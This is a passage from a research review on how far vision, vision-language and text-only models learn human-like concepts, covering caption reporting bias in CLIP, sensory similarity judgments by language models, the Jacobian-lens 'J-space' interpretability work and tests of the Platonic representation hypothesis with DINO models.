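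Word-by-word captioning doesn't depend on the batch in this way. A model that can't detect the arrangement has to guess whenever the next word is "left" or "right", just as it had to guess the color of the mug. This may be one reason LLaVA and Molmo score higher than OpenCLIP on the spatial test, although they were also trained on questions and instructions written for the purpose.

### Captions written on request

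People can easily supply the missing facts when asked. Kamath and colleagues had workers caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. The table gives the percentage of captions with each kind of information.

| Instructions | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Molmo | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
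| Request for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The instructions for LLaVA and Molmo ask for positions and counts, and people mostly added those. Requiring at least 50 words roughly doubled the share of captions with spatial relations and counts but produced no negation and nothing about time, so short captions don't fully explain the omissions.

Captions written by a language model have the same problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training text, following instructions that asked for counts and positions. Words for counts and positions became more common, but many of the statements were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

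To test whether more such information improves a model, Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further on two sets of about 26,000 examples. Its counting score rose from just under 50% to 54.4% when 39% of the examples involved counting, and to 50.7% when 6.9% did. The 3.7-point difference between the two results is about 19 of the 507 test pictures. The extra counting examples came from an existing set of counting questions rather than newly requested captions, so the experiment tests the proportion of counting data, not the captions themselves.

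CLIP models may not learn to tell left from right even when every caption states a spatial relation. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images and varied the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation, up to 100%. Left-right accuracy on the What's Up benchmark averaged 50.0%, which is chance, and didn't rise with the share of spatial captions. Adding each image's mirrored counterpart to the batch didn't help either. The text encoder gave the words "left" and "right" almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 even when every caption stated a relation. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou explain that the two words occur in nearly identical contexts and the loss never forces the model to separate them. Training moves images apart along the difference between their caption vectors, so when that difference is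 tiny, the image encoder also has little to learn from.

A simpler experiment had the opposite result. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) used images that were rows of ten pixels, with each object a single numbered pixel. Every caption for two objects stated which one was on the left. With enough different objects, a small CLIP-style model learned the relation and applied it to pairs it had never seen together, so the contrastive loss can teach left and right in principle. But that model was trained for 10,000 passes through a tiny dataset whose images contained only objects and their positions. The 24 larger models were trained for about 78 passes through real photographs, where the names of the objects are usually enough to identify the right caption. A model can't learn the missing facts from captions unless the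 captions state them, but whether it learns them when they are stated depends on how much using them lowers the loss.

### Missing from the encoder, or not used?

A model can fail a spatial test because its vision encoder doesn't represent how objects are arranged, or because a later step doesn't use that information. CLIP's image encoder computes a vector for each small patch of the image, then pools these into a single vector, which CLIP compares with captions. The information could be lost at either stage, or it could be present in the final vector and still not affect the comparison.

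Mostajabdaveh and Zhou looked for it in ten CLIP-type encoders. They computed each image's vector z(I) and the vector of its mirror image, and kept only the part that mirroring reverses:

z⁻(I) = ½ [z(I) − z(mirrored I)].

On the What's Up photographs, a linear probe on z⁻ identified which object was on the left with 77% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. Matching the photographs with captions stayed at chance for all ten encoders. A search through a million captions found a pair that worked for only one encoder, with about 68% accuracy, so bad wording wasn't the reason.

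Pooling was the problem in a second test, which used cut-out objects on a plain background. The pooled vector showed whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine of the ten encoders it didn't show which object was where. The patches still contained this information, which can be read without any training. Let pⱼ be the vector of patch j, xⱼ its horizontal position from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and t the vector of a word. The sum Σ xⱼ ⟨pⱼ, t⟩ is larger when the patches that match the word are further to the right, so comparing the sums for "dog" and "sofa" gives their left-to-right order. On a collection of 118,287 photographs, adding this calculation raised left-right accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96%.

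CLIP has a similar difficulty with word order. Given an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, it can't reliably choose between the correct caption and one with the colors swapped. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) measured accuracies of 50% to 56% on such choices. Yet linear probes could identify the color of a given object with at least 95% accuracy from the image vector and 99% from the text vector. Some of that accuracy doesn't require knowing which color belongs to which object, because probes also reached 66% on images and 85% on text from encoders trained to disregard the pairing. But CLIP's higher scores suggest that both of its encoders represent the pairing, in forms that don't match. A linear map applied to the text vectors recovered much of the pairing.

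CLIP's text encoder seems to represent spatial relations more weakly than colors. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compared probes that used CLIP's final text layer with probes that used simple word counts. The layer retained nearly all of the color signal but less than a fifth of the signal for spatial relations.

The failure on negation also arises mainly from how CLIP uses text. A search for "a kitchen with no toaster" can return kitchens with toasters, because the word "toaster" still matches them. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports results on a four-way multiple-choice test from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's CLIP chose the right caption 69.1% of the time when that caption was positive, but 6.8% of the time when it contained only a negation. Pokhrel and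 colleagues then split each caption into what it affirms and what it denies, and lowered the score of a denial when the image matched the denied object. This raised a LAION-trained CLIP's score from 24.8% to 82.4% without retraining its encoders, so the image encoder could evidently already detect the objects. The higher score depends partly on comparing the answer options with each other, which isn't possible when there is only one description.

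Systems that connect an encoder to a language model can fail at a later point. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) tested models on sets of red and blue points, asking, for example, which direction the red points would have to move to line up with the blue. Using points removes the clues that familiar objects provide. Four open systems with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 47% to 52%, although such systems reach 85% to 94% on ordinary spatial tests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77% to 83%, and people without training scored 84% to 94%. Newer models have since replaced those three commercial models.

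Probes on the vision encoders recovered the direction with 83% to 85% accuracy. They did about as well on DINOv2, which learned without captions, as on CLIP. Probes on the language models still reached 80% to 86% at the point where the system produces its answer. After further training on 1,000 examples, the open systems did about as well overall as the commercial ones, while the accuracy of the encoder probes changed by less than 1 point. Rotations were much harder to recover from the encoders, at 57% to 78%, but for movement and size, the open systems mostly failed to use information they already had. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) found a similar gap for colored grids in two other open systems.

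Such systems may also answer from expectation rather than from the image. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites a comparison of 14 systems in which all capable models used the image to answer questions about left and right but relied largely on expectations for above and below. Reporting bias may contribute, because people mostly mention vertical relations in their usual form, such as posters above beds. A high score on photographs of ordinary rooms therefore doesn't show that a model detects how the objects are arranged.

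### What people say and what they see

A model trained on language learns from what people say, which is only part of what they see and know. Workers who captioned a picture "a dog and a sofa" knew which was on the left and would have said so if asked. A model trained on their captions with CLIP's loss can sort dogs and sofas much as people do, yet match the picture equally well to a caption that puts the dog on the left and one that puts it on the right.

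The similarity tests in which CLIP outperformed self-supervised models can't detect this difference, because each THINGS picture focuses on one kind of object and participants judged the objects, not their arrangement. CLIP's advantage on those tests applies to the part of human knowledge that people express in nouns.

A model can represent distinctions that captions omit. CLIP's patches encode left and right even though its captions hardly ever mention them, and DINOv2, which is trained without text, represents the movement of points about as well as CLIP does. Some of this comes from the architecture, which labels each patch with its position. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the horizontal part of that label made the answers "left" and "right" collapse. A network can therefore form human distinctions without words, which counts against language as the complete explanation. CLIP lacks the connection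 between the left-right distinction and the words for it.

Training on images alone would avoid the bias in captions but not every bias in what people record. When Kamath and colleagues asked for counts, most of the answers were "two", partly because few of the photographs showed more than two of anything.

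## How much of human concepts can a model learn from text alone?

A language model trained only on text learns about mugs from sentences people wrote, without ever processing a photograph of one. Those sentences leave out much of what people see, but they contain a lot of indirect evidence about which things are alike. Language models recover the broad arrangement of human concepts from this evidence. Studies disagree about how much of the finer detail they recover, and about how much a model gains when it also learns from images.

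### How predicting words makes vectors similar

To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a vector h and compares it with an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary:

P(w | text) = exp(u_w · h) / Σᵥ exp(uᵥ · h).

When we compare two tokens, the sum cancels out:

log [P(mug | text) / P(cup | text)] = (u_mug − u_cup) · h.

If people used "mug" and "cup" equally often in every context, the left side would always be 0, so the difference between the two words' vectors would be at right angles to every h. If the vectors h cover all directions, the difference must be zero, so words with identical uses get identical vectors.

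Words with different uses need different vectors. Suppose that after "she poured the coffee into her", the probabilities are 0.3 for "mug", 0.6 for "cup" and 0.00001 for "fork". The log ratio is −0.7 for "mug" and "cup" but 10.3 for "mug" and "fork", so this sentence pushes the vectors for "mug" and "fork" much further apart than those for "mug" and "cup". After "she drank from a paper", only "cup" is likely. To predict that, the model needs a direction that separates "mug" from "cup", and this direction reflects the materials people make mugs and cups from.

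Similar contexts can also hide a difference in meaning. "Hot" and "cold" both fit after "the water was too", much as "left" and "right" fit the same captions. Longer passages help a language model tell "hot" from "cold", since only "hot" fits after "she burned her tongue on the soup because it was too".

People describe sunsets as red or orange but seldom as green, and they are more likely to compare a violin with a cello than with a trumpet. A model that predicts such sentences well has learned something about how colors look and instruments sound to people.

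### Colors, sounds and tastes

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of this structure OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned. Each prompt described two stimuli in text, such as the color codes #FF0000 and #A020F0, and asked for a similarity rating. It also included three examples with human ratings. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and correlated the averages with human judgments. The table shows the best model's correlation for five of the six modalities.

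| Modality | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Color | 14 colors | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavors | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Correlations for loudness, the sixth modality, were also high. The lower value for consonants is less of a failure than it seems, because the judgments of two halves of the human participants correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch.

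The models' ratings also reproduced some well-known features of perception. Western listeners hear two tones an octave apart as especially similar, even though tones less than an octave apart are closer in frequency. The models' similarity ratings also peaked at an octave (12 semitones). GPT-4's color ratings reproduced the color wheel.

These results don't depend only on how people describe their experience. A code such as #A020F0 gives the amounts of red, green and blue light in a color (160, 32 and 240 out of 255), so a model can compare two colors partly by their numbers. Engineers chose those three components to suit human vision. Pitch and loudness also have numerical scales, and music textbooks explain octaves. The correlation was lowest for timbre, where a model has little more than the name of an instrument and what people have written about it. Four of the six human datasets came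 from earlier publications, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The pitch and consonant data were new, so the strong result for pitch is the most convincing.

### Where words fall short of experience

The evidence from ratings of single words is less favorable. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The ratings covered emotion, salience, mental imagery, the senses and bodily movement. Both models agreed strongly with people on properties that don't involve the senses or movement, but less strongly on those that do.

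This conflicts less with Marjieh and colleagues' results than it might seem. A model needs only relations among colors, which people often describe, to judge that violet is closer to blue than to yellow, but to rate how strongly people experience a mug through touch, it has to estimate something that reporting bias keeps out of most text. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also collected ratings of how strongly people perceive things through each sense. The larger models' ratings were closer to people's than the smaller models' were, but the ratings from every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o differed more from people's ratings than people's ratings differed from each other.

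The two studies draw opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4 benefited from training on images as well as text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* links GPT-4's better ratings to the images, which also seemed to help with touch. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the average of the other two models was no larger for color (0.15) than for pitch (0.16) or taste (0.16), and they attribute the advantage to richer text. The studies used different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement, since training on images adds little when the prompt already specifies a color as a number. But GPT-4 also differs from the earlier models in many other ways, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of images.

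### Objects and their categories

Models' concepts of concrete objects broadly agree with people's. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes a study in which Du and colleagues used odd-one-out judgments of the 1,854 THINGS objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. From each set of judgments, they derived 66 dimensions that predict the choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, and their representations resembled both the human ones and activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

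The human dimensions that a text-trained model has to recover include "animal-related", "food-related" and "tools or elongated", but also "red", "circular or round" and "long or thin", according to *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026). Writers often mention that a dog is an animal but seldom that a plate is round. Consistent with this, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that language models' representations predicted human choices on THINGS less well than the noise ceiling allows, and differed from human judgments on the visual dimensions.

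In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories. People consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for example. The researchers then took each item's vector from more than 40 language models and grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that looks for compact clusters.

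The clusters matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the average was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. Model size mattered little, as BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, came close to the best modern models, so simple statistics about which words occur together are evidently enough to separate categories such as birds and furniture.

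For typicality, however, most models' correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. The main result uses the input vectors, which a model looks up before it does any computation, so the weak correlation doesn't show that the complete model fails to distinguish typical members of a category from atypical ones.

The title's "trade-off" refers to a third test. Shani and colleagues score any grouping of items into clusters by

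L = complexity + β × distortion.

For n items in clusters of sizes n_c, the complexity is log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c, the number of bits that knowing an item's cluster gives about which item it is. Eight items in two clusters of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Putting all eight in one cluster would give 0 bits, and putting each in its own cluster would give 3. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the center of its cluster, and β sets how much distortion counts in L. A low L means that a few compact clusters cover all the items. By this standard, the models group items more efficiently than people do, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress their concepts and lose nuance that people keep.

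That conclusion depends on which vectors one uses to measure distortion, since the human data contain categories and ratings but no vectors. If the vectors come from a language model, k-means has an advantage because it looks for clusters that minimize distortion in that model's space. Human categories would then look inefficient whenever people and models arrange items differently, whether or not people keep more nuance. The weak typicality correlations are more direct evidence that the models' concepts lack detail.

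Much of the apparent disagreement between Du and colleagues and Shani and colleagues comes from their different measures. Random triplets of THINGS objects mostly contain different kinds of thing, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, so a model can do well on them by getting the broad categories right. Typicality, however, depends on differences within one category. Both sets of results are consistent with a model that separates birds from furniture as people do but differs from people on how typical robins and penguins are as birds. Du and colleagues also had their models answer questions, while Shani and colleagues read vectors directly. The next comparison shows how much the ability to answer questions can matter.

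### What instruction tuning changes

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties of a language model that best predict agreement with people. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 objects from the THINGS database. From the answers, they computed a 30-dimensional vector for each object, then rotated, shifted and scaled each model's set of vectors to fit the human set as closely as possible. Each model's score is the share of variance in the human vectors that its fitted vectors explain.

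Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. In a regression that included all the properties, its coefficient was 0.13, compared with just under 0.05 for each of the two measures of layer width. Larger models and models trained on more text also agreed better with people, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.33, but neither size nor amount of text had a significant effect in the regression. Activation function made no difference. Training on images predicted slightly lower agreement when the other properties were held constant, although the sample contained few such models.

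Studdiford and colleagues conclude that modern post-training is central to human-like concepts. They found that instruction tuning drew objects in the same category together and pushed different categories apart. In four models with published intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning and later training on preferred answers both increased agreement, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had a smaller effect.

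However, their method can't fully separate a model's concepts from its ability to do the task. A model without instruction tuning continues text and may not answer the question. Suppose two models have identical concepts, and the tuned one matches people on 90% of questions. If the other answers the question only half the time and otherwise picks one of the two objects at random, it will match people on 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70% of questions. Averaging over 35,000 answers corrects some of this random error, but probably not all of it. Consistent with this, agreement with people correlated almost as strongly with a benchmark of instruction following (0.68) as with one of general knowledge (0.71).

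Studdiford and colleagues asked models questions instead of measuring their activations, because people also answered questions and because nobody knows which layer of a model to compare with human judgments. Those are fair reasons, but measuring activations before and after instruction tuning would better test whether the tuning changes a model's concepts. If it does, some of the human-likeness of today's models comes from people's choice of which answers to train them on, not only from the text they were trained on first.

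### Brain responses to words

Brain recordings can be used to test a model's concepts without relying on its answers. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, De Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, four trained on text alone and six on text and images, with recordings of 16 people thinking about the meaning of 180 words, such as nouns and verbs. Each word appeared in six sentences in one condition and with six pictures in the other. The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each model's best layer with the recordings.

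The correlations for sentences were all low. The highest in the brain's language network was 0.10, for VisualBERT, an older model that processes words and image regions together. VisualBERT and the similar LXMERT did significantly better than BERT, the most similar text-only model. But LLaVA and the similarly built IDEFICS2 did not significantly outperform the language models they were built from. GloVe did about as well in the language network as several far larger models, although this may be partly because the researchers who made the recordings had used GloVe to choose the words.

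The text-only model Mistral also matched activity in the visual network, about as well as LXMERT and better than CLIP. Text evidently contains information related to how visual areas respond when people think about a word. Bavaresco and colleagues then retested the models trained on images after removing what each model's text-only counterpart explained. The correlation with the visual network dropped significantly for LLaVA and IDEFICS2, so part of that correlation had come from text.

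With pictures, the models trained on images had a clear lead, and VisualBERT reached 0.48 in the visual network. The comparison is uneven because only those models received the pictures that participants saw. When Bavaresco and colleagues withheld the pictures, correlations fell sharply for CLIP, ALIGN, VisualBERT and LLaVA but hardly changed for LXMERT and IDEFICS2. Training on images can therefore make a model's representation of a word more brain-like even when no image is present, but only in some models. The models also differ in size, data and design, so the study can't show which of these makes the difference.

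### Whose categories?

Languages divide the same things differently. English has one word for an uncle, while Mandarin has different words for a father's older brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother. Russian calls dark blue *siniy* and light blue *goluboy*. If a model's concepts came only from the structure of the world, the language of the prompt shouldn't affect how it sorts colors.

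Marjieh and colleagues tested this with 330 color samples. GPT-4 received each color as a code and chose one of 15 color names, in English or in Russian. The researchers gave the same task to 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers, who saw the colors on a screen. The table shows the number of samples for which each of four Russian words was the most common choice.

| Russian word | Approximate meaning | People | GPT-4 |
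|---|---|---|---|
| *siniy* | blue | 29 | 18 |
| *goluboy* | light blue | 26 | 33 |
| *fioletovyy* | violet | 32 | 27 |
| *lilovyy* | lilac | 18 | 20 |

GPT-4 categorized the same color codes differently depending on which of two languages was used, much as speakers of those languages do. But its groupings matched those of English speakers less closely than two groups of English speakers from different experiments matched each other (0.59 versus about 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping). For example, GPT-4 called 46 samples turquoise, compared with 15 for people.

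This is good evidence that a model learns each language's categories from its text. Kinship would be a useful second test because it has no equivalent of a color code from which a model could compute similarity. It is less clear whether the model also represents the colors differently in each language. The Russian prompt listed the Russian names, so a model with one shared representation of color could still follow Russian's color boundaries when choosing a name. To find out whether a model has separate concepts for each language, researchers have to look at its activations.

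### Concepts a model can put into words

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes a method for doing this, the Jacobian lens. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepts images but answers in text.

The lens identifies, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Let h_ℓ be the activation vector at layer ℓ. A small change to it affects the final layer at the same position and at every later one, and the matrix of derivatives describes how. Averaging these matrices over positions and a thousand varied texts gives

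J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

The final layer compares its vector with the output vectors u_w, so the direction for token w at layer ℓ is u_w J_ℓ. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves a general readiness to output the word. The J-space consists of the activations that are positively weighted sums of a few of these directions, typically up to 25.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" illustrates the method. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model had used the concept of a spider as an intermediate step.

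Another prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers, the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active, along with the Chinese answer. Replacing the English directions with those for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". The paper interprets this as the model in some sense thinking in English and translating at the end. It cites Wendler and colleagues, who also found English-like intermediate steps in a model processing other languages.

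The result shows that a direction associated with English words affects a Chinese answer, so the two languages share at least part of the computation. The shared part isn't necessarily English. A concept of size common to both languages could lie closest to an English word because English is so prominent in the training text, and the lens can only label it with tokens. Either way, a shared representation could fit English categories better than those of other languages. One example with "big" can't test for this, since the concept is similar in English and Chinese. Words for uncles or shades of blue would be more informative because their categories vary more across languages.

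### The part without words

The J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in the activations. To test what it does, the researchers computed a vector for each of many concepts and split it into a part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another by swapping one of the two parts. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

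The J-space also matters for multi-step reasoning. In questions like the one about the spider, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the J-space fixed so that the remainder couldn't influence it. Removing the most active J-space directions reduced accuracy on such questions almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently, classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

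Much of what a model does with language doesn't depend on the representations it can report. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the passage's language as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The information that the text was Spanish must also have been present elsewhere in the model, in a form that the swap didn't affect.

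What the model represents outside the J-space may still be familiar to people. When continuing a text with lines of about 46 characters, the model broke its lines at the right width, although no number appeared in the J-space. When asked for the number of characters, it used the J-space. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties there changed the answer from 46 to 65 but didn't change the line breaks. Line width is an ordinary human concept. Most of the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space concern grammar and similar bookkeeping, which people also handle without being able to describe how.

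The readable words don't prove that the model's concepts are human, though, because the lens can only return tokens, which come from human vocabulary. A concept without a single-token name may appear as several unrelated words or not at all, and some of the readings made no sense to the researchers. As with the "sentiment neuron", a direction labeled "big" may also respond to things that people wouldn't call big. The swaps are stronger evidence, because they show that the rest of the network uses the direction for "spider" or "France" much as the word suggests. But in a test with 16 kinds of question, such as the capital or language of a country, an ordinary swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials.

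The paper offers two possible reasons why the reportable part of a language model is organized around words. One is that the model can act only by producing tokens, so intermediate results in a similar format are easy to use. The other is that its input also consists largely of tokens, so a shared format saves translation between the two. If the first reason is right, a model that can also generate images might develop a visual part of its J-space, with contents that no word describes.

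## Do vision models trained without language arrive at the same concepts?

A vision model trained only on images, such as DINO, learns its concepts without words. If it still groups things as a language model does, that supports the shared-world explanation, because the two models share neither their inputs nor their training objective. Such agreement is central to Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks trained on different kinds of data improve, they increasingly agree on which items are alike because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. There is good evidence for some agreement, but it is much less clear how detailed it is and whether it would remain if people had not taken and selected the pictures.

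### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other. The models had different architectures, training objectives and datasets. The researchers tested them on a broad set of visual tasks and measured how many nearest neighbors they shared on photographs of places. Models that solved more of the tasks shared more neighbors with each other, while the weak models shared fewer, both with the strong models and among themselves.

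Researchers have also joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, with a small trained layer in between. The combined network still worked when one network had learned from ImageNet's photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places. In a later study of this kind, self-supervised networks were largely compatible with networks trained on labels. However, all these networks learned from photographs that people took, so the way people tend to take photographs could explain the agreement just as well as the fact that the photographs show the same world.

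Huh and colleagues also compared the vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. The better a language model predicted web text, the more neighbors it shared with the vision models. Language models that shared more neighbors with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. In a separate test, the overlap rose when the captions were more detailed. This fits their view that a representation learned from poor descriptions can match a richer one only in the information those descriptions contain.

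The clearest example in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is color. The paper calculates how similar colors are from how often they occur near each other in small photographs, and obtains nearly the same arrangement as from language models. Both arrangements resemble CIELAB, a color scale designed to match human perception. Pixel statistics may be enough because neighboring pixels often belong to one surface, whose color changes gradually with the light. The calculation used no captions, so the result is good evidence for the shared-world explanation. However, cameras record red, green and blue because those suit the human eye, and a sensor built for a bee would produce a different arrangement.

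### Where the agreement stops

Koepke and colleagues, whose denser collections nearly eliminated the overlap between exact neighbors, also rechecked whether stronger language models match vision models more closely. With a million items instead of 1,024, stronger language models no longer shared noticeably more of their ten nearest neighbors with DINOv2. The trend returned when the neighborhoods covered 1% of the collection. The original result therefore shows only that better language models group items into broad neighborhoods more like those of vision models.

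The trend also seems to level off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many released after the original study, and checked whether the newer ones followed that study's trend line. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the newer models' overlap with DINOv2 worse than a single average value would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). This was still true when they left out models with post-training and when they used larger versions of DINOv2. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the line still had some predictive value (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). This objection is weaker than the one about density, because there is no obvious reason why a model that gets better at logic puzzles should also learn more about what things look like.

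Short captions may also limit the language models. Koepke and colleagues tested this with ImageNet pictures and captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) and compared the results with the agreement between two models of the same modality.

| Comparison | RSA |
|---|---|
| Two vision models of the same family | about 0.95 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | about 0.82 |
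| DINOv2 and language models, all directions | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 and language models, three main directions only | 0.75 |

Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Beyond that length, agreement stayed at 51% to 58% of the level that vision models reach with each other, so missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap. Comparing only the three main directions of variation gave the best agreement. Adding the remaining directions lowered it, even though they carried structure that each model represented consistently. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share a coarse layout but organize the details differently.

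The researchers also found that the models agreed more on pictures of a single class, such as different photographs of one breed of dog, than over all pairs. Agreement within a class reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, compared with 51% to 58% over all pairs. This complicates the account above, because the models don't simply disagree more as distinctions get finer. When the researchers averaged all pictures of each class, the correlation between classes was also fairly high, at 0.79. Almost all pairs in the full set combine pictures from different classes, so the low overall figure may come from individual pictures that show things from more than one class, such as a dog on a sofa, which one model might place closer to furniture than the other does.

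The evidence is weaker for other kinds of recording. With video, stronger language models agreed only slightly better with the vision model, and with sound recordings they agreed no better. Koepke and colleagues suspect that the lack of improvement with sound is partly due to the recordings' short captions.

Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower form of the hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian. After they corrected for chance, the models' representations still matched in which items were neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were. This weaker agreement may be enough for models to share concepts. A vision model and a language model could both group dogs together and boats together, even if the two groups were much further apart in the vision model. But such broad groups don't show that the models separate mugs from cups at the same point.

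### Two scores for the DINO models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares models' activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* also compares their J-spaces, the directions in a model's activations that make a particular output more likely. Its test of self-supervised vision models compares 14 versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with 23 language models, using 161 ImageNet classes whose names are single tokens.

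For the ordinary activations, each class has one vector from a DINO model, averaged over pictures of the class, and one from a language model, averaged over text snippets that end with the class's name. The score measures how many of a class's ten nearest neighbors, among the 160 other classes, are the same in both models, rescaled so that chance is 0. The DINO models scored 0.215, or 2.6 shared neighbors out of ten, compared with 0.6 by chance. Shuffling the class names gave a score of 0.014.

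The result can't be compared directly with the 0.16 from the original study. This test is even coarser, because ten neighbors make up 6% of its 160 items, compared with 1% of about a thousand in the original. It does show that some agreement is possible without training on captions or labels. Standard vision transformers trained on ImageNet's labels scored 0.227, hardly more than the DINO models. The two groups were trained on different images, so the small difference doesn't measure the effect of labels, but it gives no sign that labels are necessary.

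J-space requires an output for each class, and a DINO model has none. The researchers therefore left each model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of it to recognize ImageNet's classes. The classifier's weight vector for each class takes the place of a word's output vector in a language model. Two classes are close in J-space if pushing the activations toward one also tends to push them toward the other. The score measures how well these relations between classes, such as "dog" and "wolf", match those in a language model.

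| Vision models | Activations | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and DINOv3, with an added classifier | 0.215 | 0.140 |
| The same with random internal layers and a new classifier | not reported | 0.174 |
| Transformers trained on ImageNet labels | 0.227 | 0.245 |

The DINO models' J-space score of 0.140 is weak evidence, even though it is ten times the shuffled baseline, because networks with random internal layers scored higher (second row). Those layers had learned nothing, so the agreement must have come from the classifier, which learned from labeled pictures that, for instance, two kinds of fish look alike. Connections that skip the layers let this information through. The DINO models' trained layers add no detectable agreement in J-space.

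The J-space score also fell with size, by 0.022 for every tenfold increase in parameters. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* suggests that J-space agreement needs a network trained all the way through to a meaningful output, but it doesn't test why the score falls. One plausible reason is that the later layers of a larger DINO model are more specialized for DINO's own objective, so they distort the directions of a classifier added afterwards more as those directions pass back through them. The fall could also be partly an accident of the sample. Its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.046, which nearly includes zero, and the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, exists only in the DINOv3 family. The J-space score concerns the path from the representation to an output that the model never learned to produce, so a lower score doesn't mean that larger DINO models group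 pictures less as language models do.

Two further results suggest that the missing output matters more than the missing language. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, most of the J-space agreement came from the text encoder. With its contribution removed, the image encoders' agreement with language models fell to between 0.02 and 0.13, so models trained with captions fail the same test. V-JEPA 2, a video model trained without labels, did well with a more powerful, multi-layer classifier that its developers had trained to recognize actions. Its J-space agreed with those of label-trained video models as closely as theirs agreed with each other, and replacing its internal layers with random ones greatly reduced the agreement. This test compared V-JEPA 2 with other video models, not language models, so it isn't a direct counterexample to the DINO result.

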